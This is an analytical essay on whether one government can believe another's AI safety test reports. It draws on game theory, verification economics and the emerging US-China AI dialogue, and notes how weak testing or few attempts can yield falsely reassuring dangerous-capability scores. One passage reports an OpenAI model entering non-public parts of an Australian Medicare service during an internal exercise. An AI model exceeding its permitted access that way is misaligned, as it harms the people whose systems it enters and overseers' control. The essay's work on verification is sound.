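# How far to believe a state's AI safety report that may be exposed as false later

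## Why a state's AI safety report cannot be checked on arrival

An AI safety report gives an AI model's results on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. AI companies already write such reports about their own models, and governments may soon send them to each other. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. US officials expect the talks to cover how each side tests its advanced models.

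Suppose that in one of these exchanges, a government writes to tell a rival that a company on its territory has trained a new model and will put it into use next month. It says testers tried to get the model to plan the production of a pathogen and to take over the controls of a simulated power grid, and that the model fell short of the danger threshold on both tasks. The rival has neither the model nor the test logs, and it has a few weeks to decide whether to accept the launch or treat it as a threat. A statement like this about the safety of a state's AI models is an unverified report if the recipient cannot check it when it arrives.

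### What the recipient would need

A fuller report would name the exact version of the model, the abilities the testers looked for, how hard they tried to bring them out, the scores, the threshold and the safeguards around the finished product. All the evidence for these is inside the sender's borders.

The most direct check is to rerun the tests. The recipient needs the model's weights to do this, which are the numbers set during training that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and build on it, so sending them to a rival amounts to giving the model away. The sender could instead offer supervised access through an interface. That gives away less, but the sender controls the interface and could connect it to a safer model than the one it reported on.

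Sharing test logs raises a similar problem. The logs record what the testers asked and what the model answered, and in a test of weapons knowledge the most informative answers are hazardous. A rival can also use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless. An American official who had to approve sending Beijing several thousand transcripts from an unreleased model would presumably think first of the risk of distillation.

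Even logs that look complete would be limited evidence, because the sender can leave out the bad runs. A low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try very hard to find it. Testers often get much better results from the same model by giving it better tools or more attempts, so a developer who wants a low score can get one without forging anything.

Older arms control was easier to check. Missile silos are large and stay in place, so a satellite can count them without the owner's help. An AI model is a file, and a data centre that runs the tested version looks the same from outside as one that runs a version without the safeguards. Once a developer releases a model, foreign testers can probe it themselves. This creates partial verifiability, which means the recipient could catch some false statements but not others. Foreign testers cannot probe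 models that companies use only internally.

All this concerns whether the sender describes its test results truthfully, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe, because the tests may have missed something. From here on, a false report means one whose authors know it is untrue. Honest mistakes and omissions do not count, although they can mislead the recipient just as badly. A report can at most persuade the recipient that the tests went as described. How much the recipient can then conclude about the model depends on how good the tests were.

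### Cheap talk

Economists and game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it, so a liar can send it as easily as an honest sender. Such a message can achieve little, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model is either safe or dangerous, and the sender's tests correctly identify which. Before receiving a report, the recipient thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is safe. The sender can report "passed" or "failed". It wants the recipient to believe the model is safe, and wants this just as much when the model is dangerous, because in both cases it would like its rival to relax.

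Suppose first that the recipient believes whatever the sender reports. A sender with good results then reports "passed", and so does a sender with bad results, because lying carries no penalty and brings the reaction it wants. Once the recipient realises that it will hear "passed" either way, the report should leave its belief at the initial 60%.

The same reasoning in symbols makes it possible to say how far a somewhat more honest sender should move the recipient. Write p for the recipient's belief before the report that the results are good. Write q for the lying rate, the recipient's probability that a state with bad results would report good ones. If a state with good results always reports them, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives

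belief after "passed" = p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

If p = 0.6 and q = 1, the probability that the results are good stays at 0.6. It rises to 0.75 if q = 0.5 and to about 0.88 if q = 0.2. The recipient becomes certain only if q = 0. The calculation is simpler in odds, because the report multiplies the odds that the results are good by 1/q. This factor is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the report is if the results are good than if they are bad. If q = 0.5, the factor is 2, and the odds rise from 3:2 to 3:1.

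With pure cheap talk, a long report is no more informative than a single word. Suppose the sender can choose among thousands of possible reports, from one line to two hundred pages with charts, and that two of the reports it actually sends leave the recipient with different beliefs. A sender would always choose the more reassuring of the two, whether its results were good or bad. Nobody would send the other, which contradicts the assumption. Every report in use must therefore leave the recipient with the same belief, which can only be the one it held at the start. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, or a babbling equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side can do better by changing its own conduct alone. Here the sender reassures the recipient whatever the facts are, and the recipient ignores the report.

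Real governments do not always meet the argument's assumptions. Detail makes a report more credible if it takes real work to fabricate, because sending a false report then takes effort. Some officials dislike lying, or would have to involve too many colleagues to do it comfortably, and an analyst with evidence of this can reasonably set q below 1. Interests can also overlap, since a government frightened of its own model may want its rival to be frightened too. But an analyst should not assume any of this about a competitor that gains commercially and militarily from being believed. Without such evidence, the safe starting point is that "passed" means very little.

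### A chance that the lie comes out later

The example also assumed that the truth never emerges. Without that assumption, the recipient still cannot check the report on arrival and still has to act on it, but evidence that the report was false may appear later, whether from a defector, an intelligence service, an accident or new tests. Exposure is the arrival of such evidence after the recipient has acted.

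Exposure comes too late to protect the recipient from the lie in front of it. What it can do is change the sender's calculation beforehand. A state with bad results now has two quantities to compare:

- The gain from lying (B) is what the state gets when the recipient accepts its report of good results. It might be a launch without foreign protest, or a rival that does not tighten its chip controls.
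- The exposure penalty (L) is what the state loses if the falsehood comes out, measured in the same units as B. Sanctions could be part of it, and so could the collapse of a useful agreement or the disbelief that meets its next report.

If the penalty is large enough, and exposure is likely and prompt enough, a state with bad results no longer gains by lying. A state with good results has much less to fear, as long as the recipient does not mistake a true report for a lie. The original example lacked this difference between the two senders, which gives the recipient a reason to set q below 1 without assuming that the sender is naturally honest.

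Credibility is how far a report should move the recipient's belief, measured by the likelihood ratio 1/q. A report with a credibility of 1 should change nothing, and one with a credibility of 5 should multiply the odds by five. Credibility depends on the particular report and situation, so the same ministry could deserve belief about a model that foreign testers will be able to use next month but almost none about a model that will never leave a military laboratory.

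The risk of later exposure makes a report more believable on arrival only if the sender is aware of that risk. A recipient with an excellent spy inside the sender's testing institute will probably catch a lie later, but the spy can't deter a sender who doesn't know the spy exists. The recipient therefore has no more reason to believe the report when it arrives than it would without the spy.

### Where reporting between the United States and China stands

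No agreement yet obliges the United States or China to send the other its test results. They have only a new official dialogue on AI, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed in Beijing in May 2026 without formalising it. On 20 September, Lim and Kok report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that a first dialogue had taken place within that month's trade talks.

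The two leaders adopted both ideas at their Washington summit a few days later. The public text is very short. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), gave AI one item out of eight, just above the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. Under that item the two sides establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November 2026, and agree to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House promised a meeting "by November", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", so the two governments do not even share a name for the forum.)

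It is unclear whether the November session took place. A week before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The AI result that Bessent reported was an understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions. The Reuters account, which AsiaOne carried as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent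 says* (2026), does not mention the alert channel or a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next") still gave November as the date of the next session. By early December, there was no public sign that the session had taken place or produced anything.

The military understanding is a good example of a promise that is hard to check, because neither side can look inside the other's command systems to see whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice.

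A notice sent through the incident channel is in one respect easier to believe than a safety report, because the two sides' interests partly overlap. A government whose model has accidentally broken into a rival's networks may badly want the rival to know that it was an accident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice, so one could misread a technical failure as an attack. A notice that admits a failure is more believable than a boast, since the sender would rarely invent a failure. But a state that had attacked on purpose would also like to call it an accident, so the claim that it was an accident is not credible by itself.

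Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism needs only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not prior strategic trust. That seems right for accidents that threaten both countries. It applies less well to a report that a new model is safe, because the sender gains from being believed whether or not the report is true. Earlier hotlines also have a discouraging record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

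Most details of how the channel would work are still undecided. Public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents call for a notice or what should happen after one, as EconoTimes found in mid-November. In September Bessent described the trigger as an incident that could threaten national security, but by November he described it as a serious incident involving one side's models. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. That incident was hardly a threat to Chinese national security but might well count as serious, so whether a similar one would call for a notice could depend on which description applies.

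Chinese commentators have seen the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue in November will discuss") lists what the two governments would have to settle: what counts as a major risk, which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, which incidents a state must report, how fast and with what information, and what happens if it fails to report.

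The last item is the closest thing in the public discussion to an exposure penalty, but it depends on the earlier ones. Until someone defines a reportable incident, a government that stays silent about an incident breaks no rule and makes no false statement. Its rival may learn everything about the incident a year later and still be unable to show that the government lied.

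## Finding the statements that later evidence could contradict

If a government says nothing about an incident, there is no statement for later evidence to contradict, and even forty pages of reassurance may contain few statements that evidence could contradict. So before estimating how likely exposure is, an analyst has to go through the report sentence by sentence and ask what evidence could turn up if that sentence were untrue. For many official sentences, no such evidence could turn up, so the risk of exposure gives no reason to believe them.

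### What a sender with bad results can get away with

Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986) gave economists a standard model of partial verifiability, which Strausz restates in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (2017). The sender has a "type" θ, meaning whatever it knows and the recipient does not, and can send only the messages in a set M(θ). If that set contains every message, the result is cheap talk, and if it contains only the truth, the sender cannot lie. Partial verifiability covers everything in between, where a message proves only that the sender is one of the types that could have sent it.

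Their best-known example has three types, which here can stand for a dangerous, a borderline and a safe model. A developer with a dangerous model can call it dangerous or borderline, but not safe. A developer with a borderline model can call it borderline or safe, and one with a safe model can only call it safe. Suppose the recipient wants to accept borderline and safe models and object to dangerous ones. If it accepts both "borderline" and "safe" reports, the developer of the dangerous model can get it accepted by calling it borderline. The recipient should therefore accept only "safe" reports. The developer of the borderline model will then exaggerate, which does no harm because the recipient wanted to accept that model anyway, while the developer of the dangerous model can't make the report needed for acceptance.

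Statements deserve more weight when a state with bad results could not safely make them. A modest admission, such as "some residual risk", may deserve less belief than a strong claim if a state with terrible results could make the admission just as easily.

Green and Laffont's senders cannot send a message outside the set M(θ), but a government can write whatever it likes. For a safety report, M(θ) is therefore better understood as the statements that would not be exposed as false. A false statement outside that set risks exposure, but whether it would be caught is uncertain. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) replaces the fixed set with a probability that one type passes for another, which depends on what the recipient asks for, such as which questions or documents. A recipient can thus change how much of a report is open to contradiction by asking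 for different statements.

### Lies, selections, vague statements and errors

Suppose testers agree before testing that a model is dangerous if it takes over a simulated power grid at least twice in ten attempts. It succeeds three times. The ministry that sends the safety report to the rival government has several ways to hide this.

The state could write that the model failed all ten attempts even though it knows at least one succeeded. That would be an outright lie, which *Lying and deception in games* (Sobel, 2020) loosely defines as a statement the speaker believes is false. The logs would contradict it, and so would a tester who defected.

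The ministry could write that the model failed to gain control in seven attempts, which is true. *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (Eilat and Neeman, 2023) would still count this as deception, because it defines deception as leaving the recipient with a different belief from the one it should have held given the facts. But anyone who later obtains the logs will find seven failures, as reported. The rival may trust the ministry less afterwards, yet it can't point to a false sentence, and a ministry that expects a dispute over its wording will have considered this when writing the report.

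The ministry could instead write that testing "raised no serious concerns". *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) treats a statement as a set of possible facts. The statement is an outright lie if the set excludes the truth, and a lie of omission if the set includes the truth along with other possibilities. The phrase "no serious concerns" covers nearly every possible test result, because the ministry decides what counts as serious, so almost no later evidence could contradict it.

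Honest errors are harder to deal with because they can produce the same statement as a lie. If a grader misreads three logs and the ministry reports ten failures in good faith, the logs will contradict the report just as they would if the ministry had lied, but they won't show whether anyone knew the report was wrong. To establish a lie, the recipient also needs evidence of what the officials had seen, such as an email or a witness. Confusing an error with a lie does its own harm, which should be considered with the exposure penalty.

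A ministry may also not know whether its statement is true. Most frontier models belong to companies, and an official may forward a company's assurance without asking for the results. In the model by Srivastava and colleagues, an uninformed sender that wants the most favourable reaction always sends the most favourable message in use, and would gain nothing by learning the facts. If the company's assurance proves false, the officials can reply that they passed on what they had heard. The recipient can make this excuse harder to use by asking the ministry to name the government body that read the logs, because later evidence could contradict that answer too.

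### Liars copy precise claims

Once recipients trust precise claims, liars have a reason to make them, so precision is not a reliable sign of honesty. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) analyzes a case where the recipient can check a claim. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1, which here can stand for how safe its AI model is, and wants the recipient's estimate to be as high as possible. The recipient wants an accurate estimate. After hearing a claim, the recipient can learn whether it is true at a cost c, but the check does not reveal the number itself.

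If all numbers are equally likely and checking is easy enough, the best equilibrium for the recipient divides senders into three groups. Senders with high numbers state them exactly and truthfully, and those with the lowest numbers falsely claim high ones just as precisely. The recipient audits a random share of these precise claims. Senders in the middle all make the same vague but true claim, which the recipient never checks.

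A simpler example from the same paper shows why nobody wants to change course. Senders above 1/2 claim to be in the upper half, and so do senders below 1/4. The rest truthfully claim to be between 1/4 and 1/2. A third of the "upper half" claims are therefore lies. The recipient's best estimate after such a claim is 3/4 if a check confirms it, 1/8 if a check exposes it, and 13/24 (about 0.54) if it does not check. The value of a check is the amount by which it reduces the recipient's expected squared error:

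1/3 × 2/3 × (3/4 − 1/8)² = 25/288, or about 0.087.

If a check costs exactly this much, the recipient is willing to check only some claims. A sender in the bottom quarter could make the middle claim and get an estimate of 3/8 for certain. If it cares only about the average estimate, claiming "upper half" is equally attractive when the recipient checks 40% of those claims, because 0.6 × 13/24 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 3/8. The middle claim is not worth checking because everyone who makes it is telling the truth.

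In the best equilibrium, the share of senders who make the vague claim is 2√c, which is a fifth if c is 0.01 and three fifths if c is 0.09. Vague claims therefore become more common as checking gets harder. Checking another state's AI tests is very hard, so on this model an analyst should expect a lot of vague language even from governments that are not lying. A vague sentence is mild evidence of middling results, because a sender with excellent results would usually want to state them. This inference is weaker for AI than in the model, since a government may also be vague to protect secrets.

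The result that recipients never check vague claims depends on all numbers being equally likely. Sadakane and Tam give a counterexample in which 80% of senders have the number 0, 10% have 0.8 and 10% have 1. With a checking cost of 0.2025, the recipient does better if senders with 0.8 and senders with 1 both claim "0.8 or 1" and the recipient always checks that claim. Similarly, a statement that a model scored below a danger threshold covers a range of scores, but it can be well worth checking if many models would fail.

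Their recipient also chooses when to check and checks before acting, whereas a leak or a defector comes later, at a time the recipient doesn't choose. The advice about where to look still applies. Intelligence officers with limited time should spend it on the precise claims, because these are the ones that liars imitate and that evidence can settle.

### An experiment with one card face up

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) reports an experiment on how people lie when the other side can check only part of what they claim. University of Nottingham students, 540 in all, played 30 rounds of a card game in pairs that changed every round. One player, the sender, received two cards, each with a value from 1 to 9, and told the other player, the receiver, their values, truthfully or not. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in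 half of the sessions, or at least 9 in the other half. The sender earned a point, worth 50p, whenever the receiver accepted the hand. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one.

In one version, the receiver saw neither card. In another, the receiver heard the claim and then picked one card to see, and in a third, the sender picked the card to show. The last two versions follow models by Glazer and Rubinstein from 2004 and 2006. In those models, a receiver who commits to the best possible rule does equally well whichever side picks the card. When a good hand needs 11, a receiver following that rule accepts only hands that contain a card of at least 7.

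| | Neither card seen | Receiver picks | Sender picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by receivers, good hand = 11 or more | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| Correct decisions by receivers, good hand = 9 or more | 64% | 87% | 83% |
| Bad hands reported truthfully, good hand = 11 or more | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| Bad hands reported truthfully, good hand = 9 or more | 16% | 19% | 23% |

Seeing one card helped receivers a great deal, and who picked the card made no significant difference, as the theory predicts. Senders reported bad hands truthfully only slightly more often, and the increases were not statistically significant, so most of the benefit came from seeing the card itself.

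Senders shifted their lies to the card the receiver could not see. When they had a bad hand with one card of 7 or more and could choose which card to show, 79% of their reports gave the high card truthfully and inflated the low one. A ministry that picks its own evidence will probably do something similar, documenting its model's best test properly and describing the others too favorably. Confirming the documented result then gives the recipient little reason to believe the rest.

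Lies also clustered at the threshold. In the 2020 version of their paper, Burdea and colleagues list every claim of a good hand from the sessions where the receiver picked the card and a good hand needed at least 11. About 27% of the 459 claims that added up to exactly 11 came from good hands, compared with about 65% of the 783 higher claims. By analogy, a test score that just clears a danger threshold deserves extra suspicion. The analogy is imperfect because an honest developer may stop improving its safeguards once the model passes, which would also put honest scores near the threshold.

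In the same version, receivers would have decided correctly 85% of the time if they had always used their single check on the higher claim and accepted only when it was true, was at least 7 and belonged to a claimed good hand. They would have been right 79% of the time if they had checked a card at random and accepted any claimed good hand whose visible card matched the claim, so it is better to check the claim that the case depends on most.

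A sender caught lying in this game lost only that round's point, so the experiment did not test whether a later penalty would keep senders honest.

### Rewriting "the model was found safe"

Ministries like to send sentences such as "The model was found safe," which hardly any later event could refute. If the model then causes a blackout in a city, the ministry can reply that someone did find it safe and was mistaken, or that the blackout involved a different model. The passive voice also makes the claim harder to refute because it hides who found the model safe.

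A recipient can ask the ministry to add one detail at a time. Each addition in the table below makes a new claim that later evidence could contradict.

| Detail added | The sentence now | Evidence that could now refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "Version 4.1 of the model was found safe." | Company records showing that the assessment was of version 4.0 |
| Test | "Testers ran the grid-takeover test on version 4.1 and found it safe." | A tester's account, or computing records, showing that nobody ran this test on version 4.1 |
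| Date | "Testers ran the grid-takeover test on version 4.1 from 3 to 14 August 2026 and found it safe." | File dates showing that training of version 4.1 ended on 20 August |
| Threshold | "Testers ran the grid-takeover test on version 4.1 from 3 to 14 August 2026, with a danger threshold of 5 successes in 100 attempts, and found it safe." | The test plan, if it set the threshold at 2 |
| Result | "From 3 to 14 August 2026, testers gave version 4.1 100 attempts at the grid-takeover test. It succeeded in 2. The danger threshold was 5." | Logs with a different count, or a retest with a much higher success rate |

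Foreign testers could refute the number in the last row without a spy. Suppose the company releases version 4.1, and they repeat the test under the same conditions and find that the model succeeds 10% of the time. A model with that success rate would succeed 2 or fewer times in a 100-attempt test only about once in 500 such tests. The ministry could still attribute its result to luck, but few people would believe it.

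The finished sentence still allows selective reporting, because the testers may have run the test five times and reported only the best batch. Adding "These were the only attempts at this test that anyone made on version 4.1" mostly fixes this, because leaving out a bad batch would then be a lie that a single engineer who remembers that batch could expose.

Some of these details are sensitive, and a government might reasonably refuse to describe a pathogen test to a rival. But the version number and the dates reveal very little, so a ministry that withholds even those is probably trying to avoid a claim that later evidence could contradict. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the wider problem of how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses ways to verify them.

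### Why test results make better targets than judgements

The last row of the table no longer uses the word "safe". Calling a model safe is a judgement, and two competent experts can read the same logs and disagree about it. If the judgement turns out badly, the people who made it can say that it was reasonable at the time, and they may be right. A test result, such as a model succeeding in 2 attempts out of 100, describes a past event that someone can check against the logs years later.

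Relying on results alone can leave out useful information. *The Limits of Verifiability* compares communication with and without evidence when the sender knows more than its evidence can prove. Tying claims to evidence makes the sender more credible but limits what it can convey. This helps when the two sides' interests differ enough and does harm when they are close. A tester may feel uneasy about a model in a way no score captures, and an ally would want to hear about it. A recipient should welcome such warnings from a rival too, but should give a rival's favourable judgement very little weight beyond that of the results behind it.

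Results can also mislead, because the sender chooses the test. Suppose a model takes over the simulated grid in 10% of attempts, and the ministry passes it if no attempt in the test succeeds. The model would pass a test of three attempts 73% of the time (0.9³), but a test of thirty only about 4% of the time. A ministry that wants a clean result can choose three attempts and truthfully report that the model never succeeded.

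The sender can also weaken a test by making little effort to bring the ability out. Ball and Kattwinkel assume that anyone can fail a test on purpose, and borrow an example from Myerson in which a good pianist can play badly but a bad pianist can't play well. A test can therefore prove that someone has an ability, but not that they lack it. In their example, if the recipient rewards failure, those who could have passed fail on purpose. Similarly, a low score on a hacking test can't prove that an AI system is unable to hack.

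If a ministry tests a model half-heartedly and accurately reports that it succeeded in 2 attempts out of 100, later evidence will not show that the report was a lie. Foreign testers might give the model better tools and see it succeed in 30 attempts out of 100, but the ministry's figure would still be a true account of what its own testers saw.

Escudé (2023) models a sender that secretly decides how much to find out and can misreport only within limits. Such a sender could investigate less and make the same claims without anyone noticing, and in equilibrium the recipient is as sceptical as possible about those claims. For an AI safety report, this means assuming the weakest test that fits the ministry's description. If the ministry gives only a score, that test is very weak. If it adds that the testers had full internet access, standard hacking tools and 400 hours of expert help, and that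 they tested the model with its safeguards switched off, a weak test no longer fits the description. A ministry that ran one anyway has made a false statement, which anyone who was present at the testing can contradict.

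## Calculating when the risk of exposure deters a false report

A ministry may decide that a false claim is worth the risk even when later evidence could contradict it. Suppose version 4.1 took over the simulated power grid in 12 of 100 attempts, the danger threshold was 5 takeovers, and the ministry is considering reporting only 2. Its choice depends on its own estimates of what it would gain by lying, how large the penalty would be and how soon it would be exposed, even if those estimates are wrong.

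### A gain that arrives at once

In the simplest case, the state gains B as soon as the rival accepts the report, and keeps it whatever happens later. A launch without foreign protest is roughly this kind of gain. Each year after the report is accepted, a lie that is still hidden has the same chance of being exposed, called the exposure rate λ. When the lie is exposed, the state loses L.

If the lie has a constant exposure rate of λ per year, the chance that it is still hidden after t years is e^(−λt). When λ = 0.1, that chance is about 90% after one year, 74% after three and 37% after ten, and the average time to exposure is ten years.

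The state also cares less about a loss the further away it is. At a discount rate r, a loss t years from now counts for e^(−rt) of its full size. A penalty ten years away counts for 61% of its size if r = 0.05, but only 5% if r = 0.3. The rate includes the chance that the relationship ends before the penalty comes, so r could easily be as high as 0.3 for a government that expects the AI dialogue to collapse within a few years, or thinks a short lead in AI will settle the rivalry for good.

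To find the expected penalty, take each short stretch of time, multiply the chance that exposure falls in it by the discounted loss, and add up the results:

L × ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) e^(−rt) dt = L × λ/(λ + r).

The fraction λ/(λ + r) comes up often below, so call it w. It is the outcome of a race: exposure arrives at rate λ, the penalty stops mattering at rate r, and w is the chance that exposure comes first. The risk of exposure deters the lie when

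B ≤ Lλ/(λ + r), or equivalently L/B ≥ 1 + r/λ.

If λ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, w is 2/3, and the penalty must be at least 1.5 times the gain. If r rises to 0.3, w falls to 1/4, and the penalty must be at least 4 times the gain. The table gives the required multiple for other exposure rates.

| Exposure rate per year | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.5 | 6 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
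| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2 |

Only the ratio of the discount rate r to the exposure rate λ matters, so doubling λ deters as much as halving r. A penalty as large as the gain would be enough to deter a perfectly patient state, even if exposure took decades on average, because under these assumptions the lie is always exposed eventually. Judging which row of the table is realistic requires evidence about how lies like this come out.

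If a state's numbers are known, the condition determines whether it would lie about bad results. But the rival has to guess those numbers, so the rate q at which it expects a state with bad results to lie is the probability it assigns to that state's L/B being less than 1 + r/λ.

### A gain that stops when the lie comes out

Other gains build up over time. If the false report persuades a rival not to tighten its chip controls, the state benefits every year until the rival learns the truth. Write b for this yearly gain. Its expected discounted value is b/(λ + r), and the expected penalty is still λL/(λ + r), so the risk of exposure deters the lie when

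λL ≥ b.

The discount rate has dropped out because the state faces the same trade-off in every year that the lie stays hidden. It receives b and runs a chance λ of losing L. If the expected loss outweighs the gain, caring less about later years doesn't make lying worthwhile. If λ = 0.1, the penalty must be worth ten years of the gain to deter the lie.

In this case, L covers only the losses that exposure causes beyond ending the gain itself, such as sanctions. If the rival responds to exposure only by imposing the chip controls it would have imposed without the false report, L is zero, because the formula already accounts for the end of the state's yearly benefit.

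The gain can continue after exposure. A company that bought a large stock of chips before the lie came out still has them afterwards. If the benefit b continues forever regardless of exposure, it is equivalent to a one-off gain of b/r. At λ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the penalty must then be worth thirty years of the gain instead of ten. Before estimating any of the rates, it is therefore worth asking whether the rival could take the benefit back.

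Many false reports would bring both an immediate gain B and a yearly gain b that stops on exposure. The condition is then λL ≥ b + (λ + r)B. Suppose the immediate gain is worth two years of the yearly gain and λ is again 0.1. The penalty L must then be worth at least 13 years of the yearly gain if r = 0.05, and at least 18 years if r = 0.3.

### When exposure comes too late to hurt

So far, the state has lost the same L, apart from discounting, whether its lie comes out after two years or twenty. But an AI model may not stay important for twenty years. By the time a defector produces the logs of version 4.1, the company may have withdrawn that version and the ministers who approved the report may have left office, so the rival may see little point in a confrontation.

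Suppose exposure after year H costs the state nothing. The expected penalty for a one-off gain becomes

Lw × (1 − e^(−(λ + r)H)).

With H = 3, λ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the last factor is about 0.36, so the penalty must be about 4.1 times the gain. Without the cutoff, 1.5 times was enough. These are the multiples for other cutoffs, all with λ = 0.1:

| Exposure stops mattering after | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 |
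|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 years | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 10 years | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| never | 1.5 | 4.0 |

A short cutoff makes patient and impatient states behave much alike. It changes little for the impatient state, which already ignored most of what might happen after year three. But the patient state was expecting its honesty to benefit it for decades. With the cutoff, deterring it from a false report would take a penalty 3.9 times the gain, even at a discount rate of zero.

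If the gain comes yearly and also stops at H, the condition is still λL ≥ b, because the benefits and risks run over the same years. The risk of exposure is least likely to deter a false report when the state gains a lot up front and exposure soon stops mattering. To avoid double counting, an analyst should put a steady yearly chance that the relationship ends in r, and use H only for a date after which exposure would clearly not matter.

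### Rare checks and large penalties

Under this condition, a large penalty can make up for a small chance of exposure. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about policing in *Crime and Punishment* (1974). In his model, people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time. If they care only about the average outcome, deterrence depends on the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment. A government can then halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment, and have the same amount of crime while spending less on police and courts. Repeating this step leads towards a tiny chance of an enormous punishment.

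A random audit of safety reports would work the same way. Suppose inspectors check a tenth of all reports soon after the launches, and each report faces only that one draw. The penalty must then be ten times the gain, or a hundred times if they check one report in a hundred. Ten times is close to the 10.8 required with a one-year cutoff, but far more than the 1.5 required when λ = 0.1. Both the audit and λ = 0.1 involve a "10% chance", but the exposure rate λ applies again every year. An analyst who hears that "about one lie in ten comes out" should therefore ask whether that means one in ten per year or one in ten ever.

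For the same reason, if the exposure rate falls, the penalty needs to rise less than proportionally to compensate. If λ halves from 0.1 to 0.05, the required multiple rises from 1.5 to 2 for a state with r = 0.05, and from 4 to 7 for one with r = 0.3.

In economics, Townsend (1979) also studies how often to audit when only one side knows the facts. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* considers two parties who share risk, such as a firm and its investor. Only the firm knows how its project turned out, and an audit is expensive. Under a fixed rule, the investor audits whenever the firm reports a poor return and never otherwise. Townsend argues for random audits because this rule is stricter than necessary. A firm with a good return would certainly be audited if it reported a poor one, so it does strictly better by telling the truth. The two sides can therefore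 lower the audit probability somewhat without tempting the firm to lie, and share the money saved.

The firm has no reason to fake a good return, because a good return obliges it to pay more. Likewise, inspectors of AI models could skip almost every report of bad results and spend their budget checking the reassuring ones. Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) later added rewards for people whose reports were confirmed by an audit. A state could similarly earn faster acceptance of its next launch, which would give it something to lose by lying even if its rival were unwilling to impose sanctions.

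In Townsend's model, the audit probability can approach zero only if there is no limit on how severe the punishment can be, and at exactly zero nothing discourages lying. Penalties between states are limited, since nobody can impose a ruinous fine on a nuclear power. If the largest available penalty is 5 times the gain from lying, the exposure rate has to be at least r/4, which is 1.25% a year for a state with r = 0.05 and 7.5% for one with r = 0.3.

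The recipient must also be willing to impose the penalty. Becker mentions that judges or juries may refuse to convict, which would undo the benefit of harsher sentences. Similarly, a government that has just signed a trade deal with the liar may prefer to call the new evidence inconclusive. If the liar expects this to happen half the time, the expected penalty is half what the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that the state cares only about the average outcome. Cautious leaders would fear a rare disaster more than the formula implies, so rare but heavy penalties would deter them better, while leaders who enjoy a gamble would fear it less. People with experience of the courts generally believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, which in Becker's model means that offenders like risk. Becker also cites estimates for seven American felonies that mostly support this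 belief. Heads of government are a different population, but people who reach the top of politics may well be more comfortable taking risks than the average citizen.

### Catching the lie before the decision

Catching a lie before acting on it is better for the recipient's immediate decision than exposing it later, but it may not deter the state from lying. Suppose the recipient has a chance d of recognising a false report in time and rejects the launch when it does. If being caught has no other consequence, the state ends up where an honest report would have put it. Lying then brings (1 − d)B on average and honesty brings nothing, so a state with bad results will lie even if d is 90%. Exposure after the decision lets the liar keep its gain for a while but can leave it worse off than if it had told the truth.

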